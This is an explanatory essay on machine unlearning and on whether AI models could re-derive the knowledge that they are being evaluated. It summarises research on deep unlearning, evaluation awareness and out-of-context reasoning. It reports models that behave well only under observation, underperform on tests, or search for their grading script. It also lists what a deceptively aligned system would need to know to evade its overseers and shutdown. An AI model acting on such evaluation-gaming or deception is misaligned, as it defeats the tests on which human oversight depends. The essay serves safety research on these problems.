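# Why knowledge a model can work out for itself resists unlearning, and whether a model could again conclude that it is being tested

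## What unlearning tries to remove, and what a model knows about being tested

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained AI model lose, or stop showing, a chosen piece of knowledge without retraining it from scratch. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces it to privacy concerns, when particular people's data had to be removed from systems already in use. The ideal result was a model indistinguishable from one trained without those data. Researchers have since turned to copyrighted text, toxic or biased output, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The same techniques might in principle apply to a model's knowledge that developers test AI systems and that its current situation is probably one of those tests.

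### Weights and prompts

A large language model holds most of what it knows in its weights, which are usually billions of numbers. Training adjusts them little by little so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. To predict well, the model has to learn facts. A model that reliably continues "the capital of France is" with "Paris" has, for practical purposes, stored that fact. But no single number holds it, so an engineer cannot find the entry and delete it.

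The model can also use information in its prompt, which is the text a user or program gives it. Reading the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. For example, a model that wasn't trained on a company's holiday policy can answer questions about the policy if an employee pastes it into the prompt.

Most unlearning methods change a model's weights but don't control what its prompt contains. *UnUnlearning* (2024) describes how someone can put the removed knowledge back in the prompt, after which the model behaves as if it had never lost it. Even perfect removal from the weights would not prevent this, so the paper argues that developers who want to keep certain content out of use will also need filters.

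### Three ways to make a model forget

Unlearning usually uses two collections of text. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a forget set, whose influence the developer wants to erase, and a retain set, which represents everything the model should still be able to do. The method then adjusts the model's weights to minimize F + λR, where F measures how far the model is from forgetting the forget set, R measures the damage to its performance on the retain set, and λ sets how much that damage counts. Methods differ mainly in how they define F.

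One family of methods raises the loss on the unwanted text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts each word, and equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Ordinary training lowers the loss, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set. Since the loss has no upper limit, the procedure has no natural stopping point, and Lizzo and Heck call such methods notoriously unstable, with harm to unrelated abilities. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to counter this harm. A later variant, negative preference optimisation, lowers the probability of the unwanted text relative to what the original model gave it, which slows the collapse of the model's other abilities.

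A second family of methods disturbs the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer. The best-known example is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. On text from the forget set, RMU pushes the activations in some layers towards a random vector, so that later layers receive something close to noise. On harmless text, a second term in the loss keeps the activations near their original values, as *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) explains.

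Developers can also train the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took multiple-choice questions, turned every incorrect option into a plain statement, and trained the model on those statements in the ordinary way. If the target were the year the World Health Organization was founded, the model would be trained on statements that it was founded in 1947, in 1949, and so on. The corresponding part of Fan and colleagues' scheme covers closely related methods, which train the model to refuse or to reply "I don't know".

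All of these methods sacrifice some of the model's other abilities to make it forget. A developer can make a model forget nearly anything by damaging it enough, so a reported success means little unless we also know how much else the model lost. Deeb and Roger, who tried one method from each family, judged them mainly at settings where accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5 per cent of its original level.

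### Relearning and re-derivation

Removed knowledge can come back in more than one way, including relearning and re-derivation. Suppose a man has forgotten which day the council collects his rubbish. If he finds a torn half of an old collection calendar and reading it brings back the rest, he has relearned the day. If he instead sees a bin in front of every house on a Wednesday evening, recalls that people on his street put their bins out the night before, and concludes that collection is on Thursday, he has re-derived it. He could have done this even if he had never known the day.

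For a language model, relearning means further training. Fan and colleagues test one form of it, giving the unlearned model a little more training (fine-tuning) on part of the forget set. In re-derivation, the model needs no further training and reasons its way to the fact from other facts it still has or from information in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a company's chief executive. Even if a developer makes a model unlearn who runs the company, a questioner may still piece it together from related facts by asking indirect questions.

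The remedies differ too. Against relearning, a developer would want the information truly out of the weights, with nothing left for a bit of training to revive. Against re-derivation that is not enough, because the man at the window has no buried memory of Thursday. Someone would have to take away his knowledge of his neighbours' habits, or the view. (Removing a fact's supports along with the fact is what *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls deep unlearning.)

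Deeb and Roger use a strict standard for removal, which requires that after unlearning the weights carry no information about what the right answer was. They apply it only to questions that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. They deliberately exclude guessable facts, since anyone who knows roughly what the organisation is can rule out a founding date a million years ago. This is a sensible way to test whether information is still in the weights, but a method could pass the test completely and leave the model able to work out every derivable fact.

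### Why a recognised test is a poor test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or used by real people in deployment. It is one part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. An early and much-cited example came from Claude 3 Opus, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Evaluators had hidden an out-of-place statement in a long text to see whether the model could retrieve it. The model remarked in passing that someone might have inserted the statement "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention" (recounted in *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

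The remark was harmless, but the ability to recognise a test may not be. Suppose an evaluator sends a model a hundred harmful requests and the model refuses all of them. A model that always refuses such requests would get this result, and so would a model that refuses only when it recognises a test, provided it recognises all hundred. Both would produce the result with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is one and the result cannot shift the evaluator's odds between them. The test is this uninformative only if recognition is very good. If the second model failed to recognise one test request in ten and complied with those, the evaluator would see about ten harmful answers.

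*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the voluntary policies of the leading AI companies and regulatory requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act rely on such scores. Often, these rules require specific protections or limits on release if a test reveals a dangerous ability. A model that hid the ability during the test would not trigger them.

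The error can run in either direction. Li and colleagues list models that behave well because they are being observed, models that deliberately underperform on tests of ability, and models that behave badly because they take the scene for a simulation without consequences. The last has some experimental support. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave one small reasoning model 2,587 pairs of prompts, identical except that one presented the task as real and the other as hypothetical. The model outright refused 16.5 per cent of the prompts framed as real and 10.7 per cent of those framed as hypothetical.

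The results of their larger experiment were less clear. They sent 200 harmful requests to 35 openly available models, with and without a line about the context. On average, the models complied 18.0 per cent of the time with the plain request, 13.2 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when it said that the situation was real. So what a model reads about its context does change what it does, but not always by making it behave better in tests than in real use. The models were also fairly small, and telling a model about a grader is not the same as the model noticing one.

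Evaluators of the strongest systems already treat this as a practical problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because of its rate of verbalised evaluation awareness, which is how often the model stated in its output or written reasoning that it was being tested. The evaluator thought the rate was high enough to make its own results unreliable.

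### The Situational Awareness Dataset

*Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs*, a workshop paper, presents the first version of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), an early attempt to measure some of this. One part tested models on how they could or could not influence the world. The other, SAD-stages, tested whether they could tell which stage of a language model's life a piece of text probably came from: pretraining (the first, longest phase of training on general text), supervised fine-tuning, testing or deployment. Only the most capable models of the time did better than chance. Telling a model in the prompt that it was a language model raised scores on the influence questions by 9 to 21 percentage points but had mixed effects on the stages questions, so the lack of such a reminder does not fully explain the models' difficulty with the stages questions.

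Laine and colleagues published the full dataset in 2024, and it covers seven components of situational awareness. Its section on oversight has 400 labelled questions, each built on a prompt that resembles either a test or real use. Later researchers have used whole transcripts instead of short excerpts, and all twelve models that Li and colleagues examined in 2026 distinguished tests from deployment better than chance.

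SAD has two weaknesses that much of the later work shares. First, it asks the model about testing directly, and as Nguyen and colleagues observe, such a question hints that a test is going on. A high score therefore shows that a model can tell it is being tested when asked, but not whether it would raise the matter unprompted. Second, SAD must partly measure sensitivity to phrasing, because when Nayan and colleagues replaced its prompts with neutral paraphrases, accuracy dropped significantly in 13 of 36 models and rose in others.

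### Four layers of testing knowledge

What a model knows about tests can be divided into four layers, which a developer would have to remove separately, if they can be removed at all.

1. *Developers test AI systems.* This is a general fact about the world, and it turns up in news stories, research papers and the companies' own reports. A blog post on keeping AI research out of training text, cross-posted as *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, lists what a deceptive model would need to know in order to play along during training. The list includes the fact that it is part of an AI model in training, and the difference between training and deployment.

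2. *Tests usually look a certain way.* A cue is any feature of a prompt or environment that is more common in tests than in real use. Nguyen and colleagues looked for cues with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Prompts that the probe classed as tests often had more structure or formatting, and real users' maths questions tended to set it off because they resemble benchmark problems. The cues go beyond the crudest features. On SAD's oversight questions the probe scored 0.816 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, while prompt length alone scored 0.584.

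3. *Particular tests have names and contents.* Many benchmarks are public, and copies of their questions can end up in training text. In a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker describes a model that often states that it remembers tasks from before, and that regularly searches its working files for the script that will grade it.

4. *This is probably a test.* Here the model applies what it knows to the case in front of it.

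A model can have stored the general fact, the typical look and the particular tests before anyone sends it a prompt. A developer could, in principle, collect text about them and put it in a forget set. But the conclusion "this is probably a test" concerns a prompt that may not have existed when training ended, so no document states it. The model has to infer it from stored knowledge and something it reads, much as the man at the window needed both to know his neighbours' habits and to see the bins.

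The distinction is not completely sharp. A model that recognises a benchmark question word for word hardly needs to reason. A sense of what tests look like may be more like a skill than a stored sentence, which would make it hard to write down in a forget set. Still, the distinction is clear enough to ask the question on which everything else depends: if a developer removed the model's knowledge of the general fact, of what tests typically look like and of particular tests, could the model still work out that it is probably being tested?

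There are roughly three views on this. Some people think removal fails because a capable model can derive the conclusion again. Others think removal still helps. For example, *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), the original version of the blog post above, suggests withholding exact evaluation protocols even from AI systems that developers trust. A third group would leave the knowledge in place and either make the test more like real use or change the model's belief about its situation, for instance by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's internal activations. Nguyen and colleagues recommend work on both kinds of change.

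## The argument that derivable knowledge comes back

Even if an unlearning method removed every trace of a fact from the model's weights, the model could still derive it from other facts it knows that together imply it. The developer could remove those facts too, but the model would then lose knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

How bad the choice is depends on how many facts must be removed. Wu, Yadav and colleagues made this measurable in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* by formally defining deep unlearning.

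### Facts, rules and deductive closure

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple, which consists of two objects and a relation between them. "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" becomes (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). A model's knowledge is a set K of such triples, and a set R of rules connects them. One of the rules is

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

where the letters can stand for anybody and ∧ means "and". In words, if X's husband is also Y's father, then Y is X's child.

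Now suppose the model knows three facts about this family:

- the marriage: (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)
- the paternity: (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)
- the target, which the developer wants to remove: (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross)

If the developer removes only the target, the facts about the marriage and the paternity remain. With Camila as X, Xavier as Z and Wyatt as Y, both conditions of the rule hold. The rule then gives (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), so a single step restores the target.

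The deductive closure of K under R, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules can add nothing. To build it, one applies every rule to every fact, adds the results, and repeats this until a round produces nothing new. If U is the set of facts that a method removed, the method has deeply unlearned a target k when

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

which means that no chain of rules leads from the remaining facts to the target. A method that removes k but leaves it deducible has achieved only superficial unlearning.

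In the example, removing the target and the marriage is enough, because nothing about Camila follows from the paternity alone. Removing the target and the paternity is also enough. Removing all three facts works too, but one of those removals is unnecessary. Wu and colleagues therefore define a minimal deep unlearning set as one that blocks the deduction and contains no smaller set that would also block it. Here there are two such sets, so the developer can choose whether the model forgets whom Camila married or who Wyatt's father is.

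Most targets can be derived in more than one way. Another rule in the study derives the target directly from "Wyatt's mother is Camila", and yet another needs only the facts that Wyatt has a sister and that Camila is the sister's mother. The developer has to block every derivation. The facts chosen for removal may themselves follow from others, so the developer has to block their derivations too. In Wu and colleagues' data, deeply unlearning one fact can mean removing more than ten. The developer usually has some choice about which facts to remove. For more than half of the facts, their search procedure found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

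### Recall and accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a method did. To compute recall, Wu and colleagues take each minimal set U*, work out what share of it the method removed, and keep the highest share:

recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that best-matching set that the model still has. Suppose the model has ten unrelated facts as well as the three about the Ross family. A method that removes only the target has a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 11/11. If it removes the target and the marriage, recall and accuracy are both 1. If it removes all three family facts, recall is 1 and accuracy is 10/11, or about 0.91.

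Any removal that blocks the deduction must include at least one whole minimal set, so its recall must be exactly 1. At a recall of 0.8, the method has removed most of a minimal set, but someone who knew all the remaining facts and rules could still deduce the target.

Finding the best-matching minimal set can take an impractical amount of computation, so Wu and colleagues generate many minimal sets at random. Their procedure lists every combination of facts that implies the target, picks one fact from each combination to remove, does the same for the facts it picked, and then restores any facts that didn't need to be removed. Since recall is the best match among the sets they found, missing a set can only lower a method's score.

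### Removing one fact from an invented family

Wu and colleagues invented a network of 100 people for their experiment. They decided against real knowledge bases because these were too patchy, sometimes recording that country A borders country B but not that B borders A. The invented network has 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules about families. They trained four openly available models until they had memorised these facts: GPT2-XL and Phi-1.5, which have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b, which have 7 and 8 billion.

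They chose 55 target facts, five for each of 11 family relations, and removed them one at a time. Two of their four methods were gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. The other two begin by overtraining a copy of the model on the target. The task vector method measures how overtraining changed the copy's weights and shifts the original's weights in the opposite direction. Who's Harry Potter keeps the original's weights unchanged and lowers the probability of words that the overtrained copy favours. Each method has a setting that makes it gentler or harsher, so each produces a range of trade-offs between recall and accuracy.

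No method reached 0.8 on both measures in any of the four models. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest, with an average accuracy of 0.77 at settings where its recall was at least 0.8. At that accuracy, the model lost roughly 160 of its other 700 or so facts to forget one. The damage was worst among facts close to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent at this level of recall left accuracy on family facts at about 0.6, while accuracy on biographical facts stayed above 0.8. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage to other facts, so the heavy damage comes from having to remove the facts that support the target as well.

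Unlearning worked better on the larger models, which counts against a simple argument that it gets harder as models become more capable. At the same level of recall, the methods kept about 0.1 more accuracy on the Llama models than on the two small ones, except for Who's Harry Potter, which did poorly everywhere. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger model captures better how facts are connected, so that removing one also weakens the facts it depends on.

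It doesn't settle the matter, though, because a more capable model may forget connected facts together but may also be better at deducing the target from whatever remains. Recall can measure only the first effect, because the definition assumes that someone will draw every possible conclusion from the surviving facts, however capable the model is. Four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, are also a small sample for identifying a trend.

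### When the supporting facts are only evidence

Much of what people know doesn't fit strict rules. Even the rule about Camila can fail in real life, since Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues therefore treat the supporting facts as evidence of varying strength, and test real-world facts that the models learned in pretraining.

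They took 200 target facts for each of two models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from a public knowledge base of more than a million triples. After applying an unlearning method, they asked the model about possible connections between the subject of the target fact and other things, and the model could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They kept each connection that the model affirmed with enough confidence, then repeated the process from the things it led to, stopping after three steps. This gave them a small map of what the model still knew that was connected to the target.

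They then showed the map to a different, stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and told it to rate from 0 to 5 how confidently one could infer the target from the map alone. They defined a method's effectiveness as the average proportion by which this rating fell after unlearning. For comparison, they computed the effectiveness an evaluator would report after looking only at the target itself.

Counting the supporting facts lowered measured effectiveness by at least 20 per cent in most cases, and by more than 30 per cent in over half. Some of the largest falls mean little because the method had hardly removed anything to begin with. One method's score on the Llama model fell 74 per cent, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. The falls are more informative where removal had seemed to work and the model had kept most of its nearby knowledge. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other facts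 scored 0.702 on the Qwen model when Wei and colleagues counted only the targets, and 0.534 when they included the supporting facts.

One of their examples concerns the firm B+H Architects, which created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model was no longer confident of this, but it was still fairly confident that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred from these two facts that the firm created Brookfield Place. This is a reasonable guess, but much weaker than the deduction about Camila's child, since companies own many buildings that their best-known architects did not design. A study that counts such guesses will find more leaks than one that counts only proofs. Whether it should count them depends on what the developer is worried about. A good guess may be enough for a model to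 reach a conclusion like "this is probably a test".

The findings also depend on how reliable the judge is. Wei and colleagues read its reasoning for 50 targets and found that it relied only on the map each time. Three doctoral students rated the same cases, and their scores tracked the judge's closely. When the judge rated a case higher than the students did, they had often missed a route through a tangled map of 50 to 100 facts. When it rated a case lower, it had typically overlooked an inference that took several steps.

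### Cutting the supporting paths

If derivable knowledge comes back because supporting facts survive, one remedy is to find those facts and remove as few as necessary. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a procedure for this, called DUMIC. They tested it on two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, using the Harry Potter books, which were probably in the models' pretraining data.

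For the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, for example, DUMIC starts at Ron and prompts the model for facts about him. Each person or thing in the answer becomes a possible next step if the model can supply a relation that connects it to Ron. DUMIC repeats this from each new person or thing until it reaches Ginny or the step limit. It also uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to read candidate names from the model's internal activations, including names that don't appear in its answer.

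The extra names raised the number of usable paths from 828 to 1,376 on Gemma and from 2,218 to 2,618 on Qwen. A developer who relied on the model's own answers to find the supporting facts would have missed many of them.

A path from Ron to Ginny may not support the target, for instance if it only shows that they both know Harry. So another language model checks whether the facts on each path support the target, and DUMIC discards the path if they don't. DUMIC also discards any path that includes a fact the model under test isn't confident about.

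The last step is to choose the cut, which is the set of facts that includes at least one from every remaining path and in which the model has the lowest total confidence. The procedure therefore tends to remove knowledge that was already shaky. Suppose there are two paths. One uses the facts that Arthur is the father of Ron (confidence 0.9) and of Ginny (0.8), and the other uses the facts that Molly is the mother of Ron (0.95) and of Ginny (0.7). The cut removes the two facts about Ginny, because their total of 1.5 is the lowest possible. The model still knows who Ron's parents are but forgets who Ginny's are, although nobody objected to it knowing that.

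Wang and colleagues chose the 100 targets with the most supporting paths. They compared removing the targets alone, removing them with all the supporting facts the search had found, and removing them with the cut. On Qwen, this meant removing 100, 616 and 236 facts respectively. They scored effectiveness on each supporting path in a separate reference map of the books. They counted a path as fully broken if the model now gave a wrong answer about any fact on it, and otherwise scored it by how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact had fallen. The table gives the results for negative preference optimisation combined with ordinary training on retained facts.

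| Model | Removed | Effectiveness | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all support | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and the cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
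| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and the cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |

The Gemma results illustrate the developer's dilemma well. Removing only the targets left most of the support in place. Removing all the support broke nearly every path, but the model then gave its original answer to only about a fifth of the questions about nearby facts. The cut avoided most of this damage but was much less effective.

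The 0.999 also overstates how well the method works. Because any wrong answer about a supporting fact counts as a broken path, a model that has become generally confused about Harry Potter gets a high score. In an extreme case, using plain gradient ascent to remove all the support from Gemma gave an effectiveness of 1.000, but the scores for nearby facts and for reasoning both fell to zero.

The results were more encouraging on Qwen, where the cut was nearly as effective as removing everything and the model still gave its original answer to 89 per cent of the questions about nearby facts. For four of the five unlearning methods, removing the targets alone scored about 0.8, so the supporting facts weakened without the developer trying to remove them. Some of the cut's advantage also came from more training. When Wang and colleagues expanded the targets-only set to 236 examples, effectiveness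 for the method in the table rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about halfway to the cut's 0.883.

Unlearning with the cut became less effective as the number of targets grew. When Wang and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with 50, 100 and 200 targets, average effectiveness with the cut fell from 0.991 to 0.915 and then to 0.729. They had ranked the targets by how many supporting paths each had, and suggest that the search found a smaller share of the paths for the targets added later. The cut may leave open any path that the search misses.

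This can't be the whole explanation. All five methods worked from the same list of facts, yet as the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, gradient ascent's score fell only from 0.992 to 0.841, while that of a simplified form of negative preference optimisation fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Perhaps the harsher methods also damaged facts that weren't on the list, which made up for gaps in the search. Either way, the trend is a problem for anyone who wants to remove a whole subject, such as AI testing, since that would involve far more than 200 facts.

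The three studies also share several authors and build on one another's measures, so they are not independent confirmations of one another.

### Whether the model makes the inference itself

These scores all measure whether the facts needed for an inference survive unlearning. Wu and colleagues calculate what follows from the surviving facts. Wei and colleagues give the facts to a different model, and Wang and colleagues check how confident the unlearned model still is of each one. None of this shows that the unlearned model would combine the facts without help when asked an ordinary question, since it may be possible to know every premise of an argument without noticing the conclusion, as people sometimes do.

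*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* comes closer, because it reports how the unlearned models themselves answered indirect questions. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. The evaluator then asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. To answer properly, the model has to connect Louis Joseph to France and France to Europe. The benchmark has six kinds of indirect question, including ones where the model has to rule out alternatives or reason backwards from a consequence that didn't happen. The score is how far accuracy fell from its level before unlearning, where 100 means complete forgetting and 0 means none.

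Some methods hid a fact much better from direct questions than from indirect ones. On the largest model, Qwen3-32B, negative preference optimisation scored 58.9 on direct questions and 15.9 on elimination questions, which require ruling out alternatives. Other methods showed the opposite gap. On Llama-3.1-8B, a method that targets particular words scored 21.0 on direct questions and 78.6 on elimination questions. Sometimes a model answered indirect questions better after unlearning than before. So the form of the question matters, but indirect questions aren't always better at recovering the fact.

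These questions also test something slightly different from re-derivation. In the Louis Joseph example, the removed fact is a step toward the answer. If the model says "Europe", it may still have the fact in a form that direct questions don't reach, which would be a failure of removal. Or it may have guessed from a French-sounding name, which would be re-derivation. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to leave known supporting facts in place, make sure that the target fact was gone, and ask for it.

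### Inference from scattered training text

An older line of research avoids this confusion by using facts that the model never knew. It studies out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws on evidence from its training text rather than from the prompt. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as a statement that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) recount in *Connecting the Dots* that the models then acted out the descriptions without having seen any examples of the behaviour.

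The training text there stated the crucial fact. Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could infer a fact that no document stated. They were considering a developer who censors dangerous knowledge from the training data but leaves hints to it scattered through other documents.

In their best-known experiment, they invented the name "City 50337" for Paris and trained GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from other cities. They did the same with four more cities, using about 5,000 statements for each. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement revealed the answer, and added some noise to the distances. When asked which city each invented name stood for, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56 per cent of the time, averaged over the five cities and ten separately trained models. It could also use what it had worked out, for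 example to pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

The model wrote no reasoning before it answered, and the prompt contained none of the distances. Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, again allowing no written reasoning, and it essentially failed. They conclude that the trained model had probably identified the city during training rather than when asked. If so, an overseer who read everything the model wrote would not have seen it make the inference.

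Other tasks tested how far this goes. In one, the models saw individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. Distinguishing a 70 per cent chance of heads from an 80 per cent chance with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models had to draw on many training examples. The probabilities they gave correctly identified which coin the model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. In another task, the hidden fact had no name, such as "City 50337", that a model could connect the evidence to. The models still did better than chance, but poorly in absolute terms.

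GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, which suggests that the ability grows with model size. They were cautious about this because the two models may differ in other ways. They also thought models of that time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences required in situations that matter for safety. Both models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current systems can do. The more lasting limitation is that each training set consisted of thousands of tidy clues to a handful of hidden facts, whereas the clues in ordinary training text are scattered among irrelevant material. Ordinary text is also more varied, though, and Treutlein and colleagues point out that this could help.

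Other studies have looked at what models infer about their sources and themselves. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) credits Berglund and colleagues' 2023 work, among others, with the finding that models absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. It suggests that the model treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis and judges it by how well the source's claims fit the rest of the training data. It also cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe the behaviour they were being trained to display. These results don't involve unlearning, but they make it harder to assume that a model lacks a fact simply because no document in its training data contains it.

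### Facts supplied in the prompt

The supporting facts can come from a prompt as well as from the model's own weights. *UnUnlearning*, by Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which the model can build from them. In the paper's toy example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

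Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger so thoroughly that it is as if the model had never come across one. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. If a user then writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

Better unlearning would not help, because the example already assumes perfect removal. Shumailov and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiments. The argument depends on the model being good at using what it reads, and it becomes stronger as the model gets better at this.

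The same point shows a gap in the definition of deep unlearning, which requires the target to lie outside Ω(K ∖ U, R), the closure of the facts left in the model. A model in use can also draw on the facts in its prompt. If P is the set of those facts, the target would have to lie outside Ω((K ∖ U) ∪ P, R), and the developer does not control P.

In the Ross family example, the developer could deeply unlearn Camila's child by removing both the target fact, that Wyatt is her child, and the fact that she is married to Xavier. If a user later mentions the marriage, the model can again deduce the target from the remaining fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father, even though the user said nothing about children.

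Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the filters they recommend would also have limits, because whether a statement is harmful can depend on its context. To protect the secret about Wyatt, a filter would have to block a harmless remark about a marriage, and it could do so only if somebody had worked out beforehand what the model could conclude from the remark.

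## The argument that removal still helps

Most people who favour removal accept that a capable model could work out some of the missing knowledge again. They still think removal is worthwhile, because this reasoning takes effort and can go wrong, and an overseer may notice it.

### Leaving AI research out of the training text

An early version of this argument appeared on Beren Millidge's blog in May 2023, as *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*. Millidge imagines an AI system that has goals of its own and behaves well during training only to protect them. To deceive people who are testing it, he argues, the system would need to know that:

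- its goals differ from its developers' goals
- the developers would probably switch it off, or stop it some other way, if they found out
- the situations it meets are almost certainly training or evaluation
- its overseers expect particular kinds of good behaviour
- certain signs distinguish real deployment, where it could start to gain power
- researchers may examine its internal activations for signs of deception, using methods it would have to understand roughly.

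Millidge thinks the system would need "almost perfect knowledge" of all this, since it would have only one chance. That seems too strong, because a system that behaved well whenever it was unsure could get by with a vague suspicion that somebody might be watching. But it would still have to recognise when nobody was watching before misbehaving, so gaps in its knowledge of deployment could keep it behaving well for a long time.

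He accepts that a system could derive almost all of the information from knowledge that covers most of the internet. He denies only that it could do so from very little information or from irrelevant information. This is a large concession, because even a heavily filtered model will have read most of the internet. The proposal therefore depends on removal making the inference harder or less complete.

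Millidge would leave out of the training data LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss AI alignment, along with the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv. He guesses that this would remove about 80 per cent of the relevant material. The effect on any one fact depends on how many documents repeat it. Suppose 100,000 documents mention that companies test AI systems, and five describe the layout of one particular test. If the filter removes 80 per cent of each group, 20,000 documents that mention the general fact will remain, but only one that describes the test.

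Millidge also answers four objections. One is that researchers want AI systems to help with alignment research, which the systems can't do well if they have never been trained on any. He would keep the research out of pretraining, check that the model is safe, and only then train it on what it needs for the job. The check should be more trustworthy because the model would have less knowledge of being checked. However, the developer would be relying on a result obtained before the model learned much about tests. If that learning changes how the model behaves, the result may no longer hold.

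Two more objections to removal are that machine-learning papers may improve a model's general reasoning and that developers are running out of high-quality training text. Millidge replies that the two forums are a tiny part of a modern training set, and that developers already leave out pornographic and copyrighted material for reasons that have little to do with safety. He is less confident about leaving out the papers. He suggests that if doing so did too much damage, developers could perhaps add plausible but subtly wrong text about alignment to mislead a misaligned system.

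The last objection is that a superintelligent system would infer whatever the filter had removed. Millidge accepts that this may be true, but replies that nobody knows yet, that removal seems very likely to have more than a slight effect, and that it takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway. This is partly because he would remove only the documents that discuss the subject, rather than attempt deep unlearning, and accept that a model could still work its way to the subject from other material.

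### What a model could rediscover

Millidge treats the information he would remove as a single body of knowledge, while Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, divides such knowledge by how hard it would be for a model to rediscover. Roger published the piece alongside his paper with Deeb, which found that current methods leave much of the information in the weights, so he is asking what developers should remove if they had a working method.

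Some information is very hard to rediscover from scratch. Roger's examples are biology, particularly virology, and most facts about an AI system's situation, such as who runs the company that made it and where that company stands in world politics. Roger therefore expects removing such information to help even if the system is very good at opaque reasoning, which its overseers can't read.

A model could probably rediscover other information with enough thinking time. Examples are the ways a misaligned AI could gain power and the idea of deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals. Others are known types of software vulnerability, persuasion strategies and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Roger thinks removing this information is very likely to help if developers do at least basic monitoring of the chain of thought, the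 reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

He adds that removal can't stop a model from putting permitted knowledge to a forbidden use, since the skills that help a student with a security exercise also help a criminal. It also can't stop a model from rediscovering forbidden information or reading it in its prompt. Developers would need other defences against these problems, such as monitoring what the model writes or using probes to read its activations.

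Roger expects rediscovery and learning from the prompt to become bigger problems as AI systems become more powerful. He hopes removal would work during the period when these systems first become both very dangerous and very useful, but he says it won't reduce the risk from "radically superintelligent AIs". His view is compatible with much of the argument from re-derivation. The disagreement is about how long removal will stay useful, and models have become much better at extended reasoning since he wrote.

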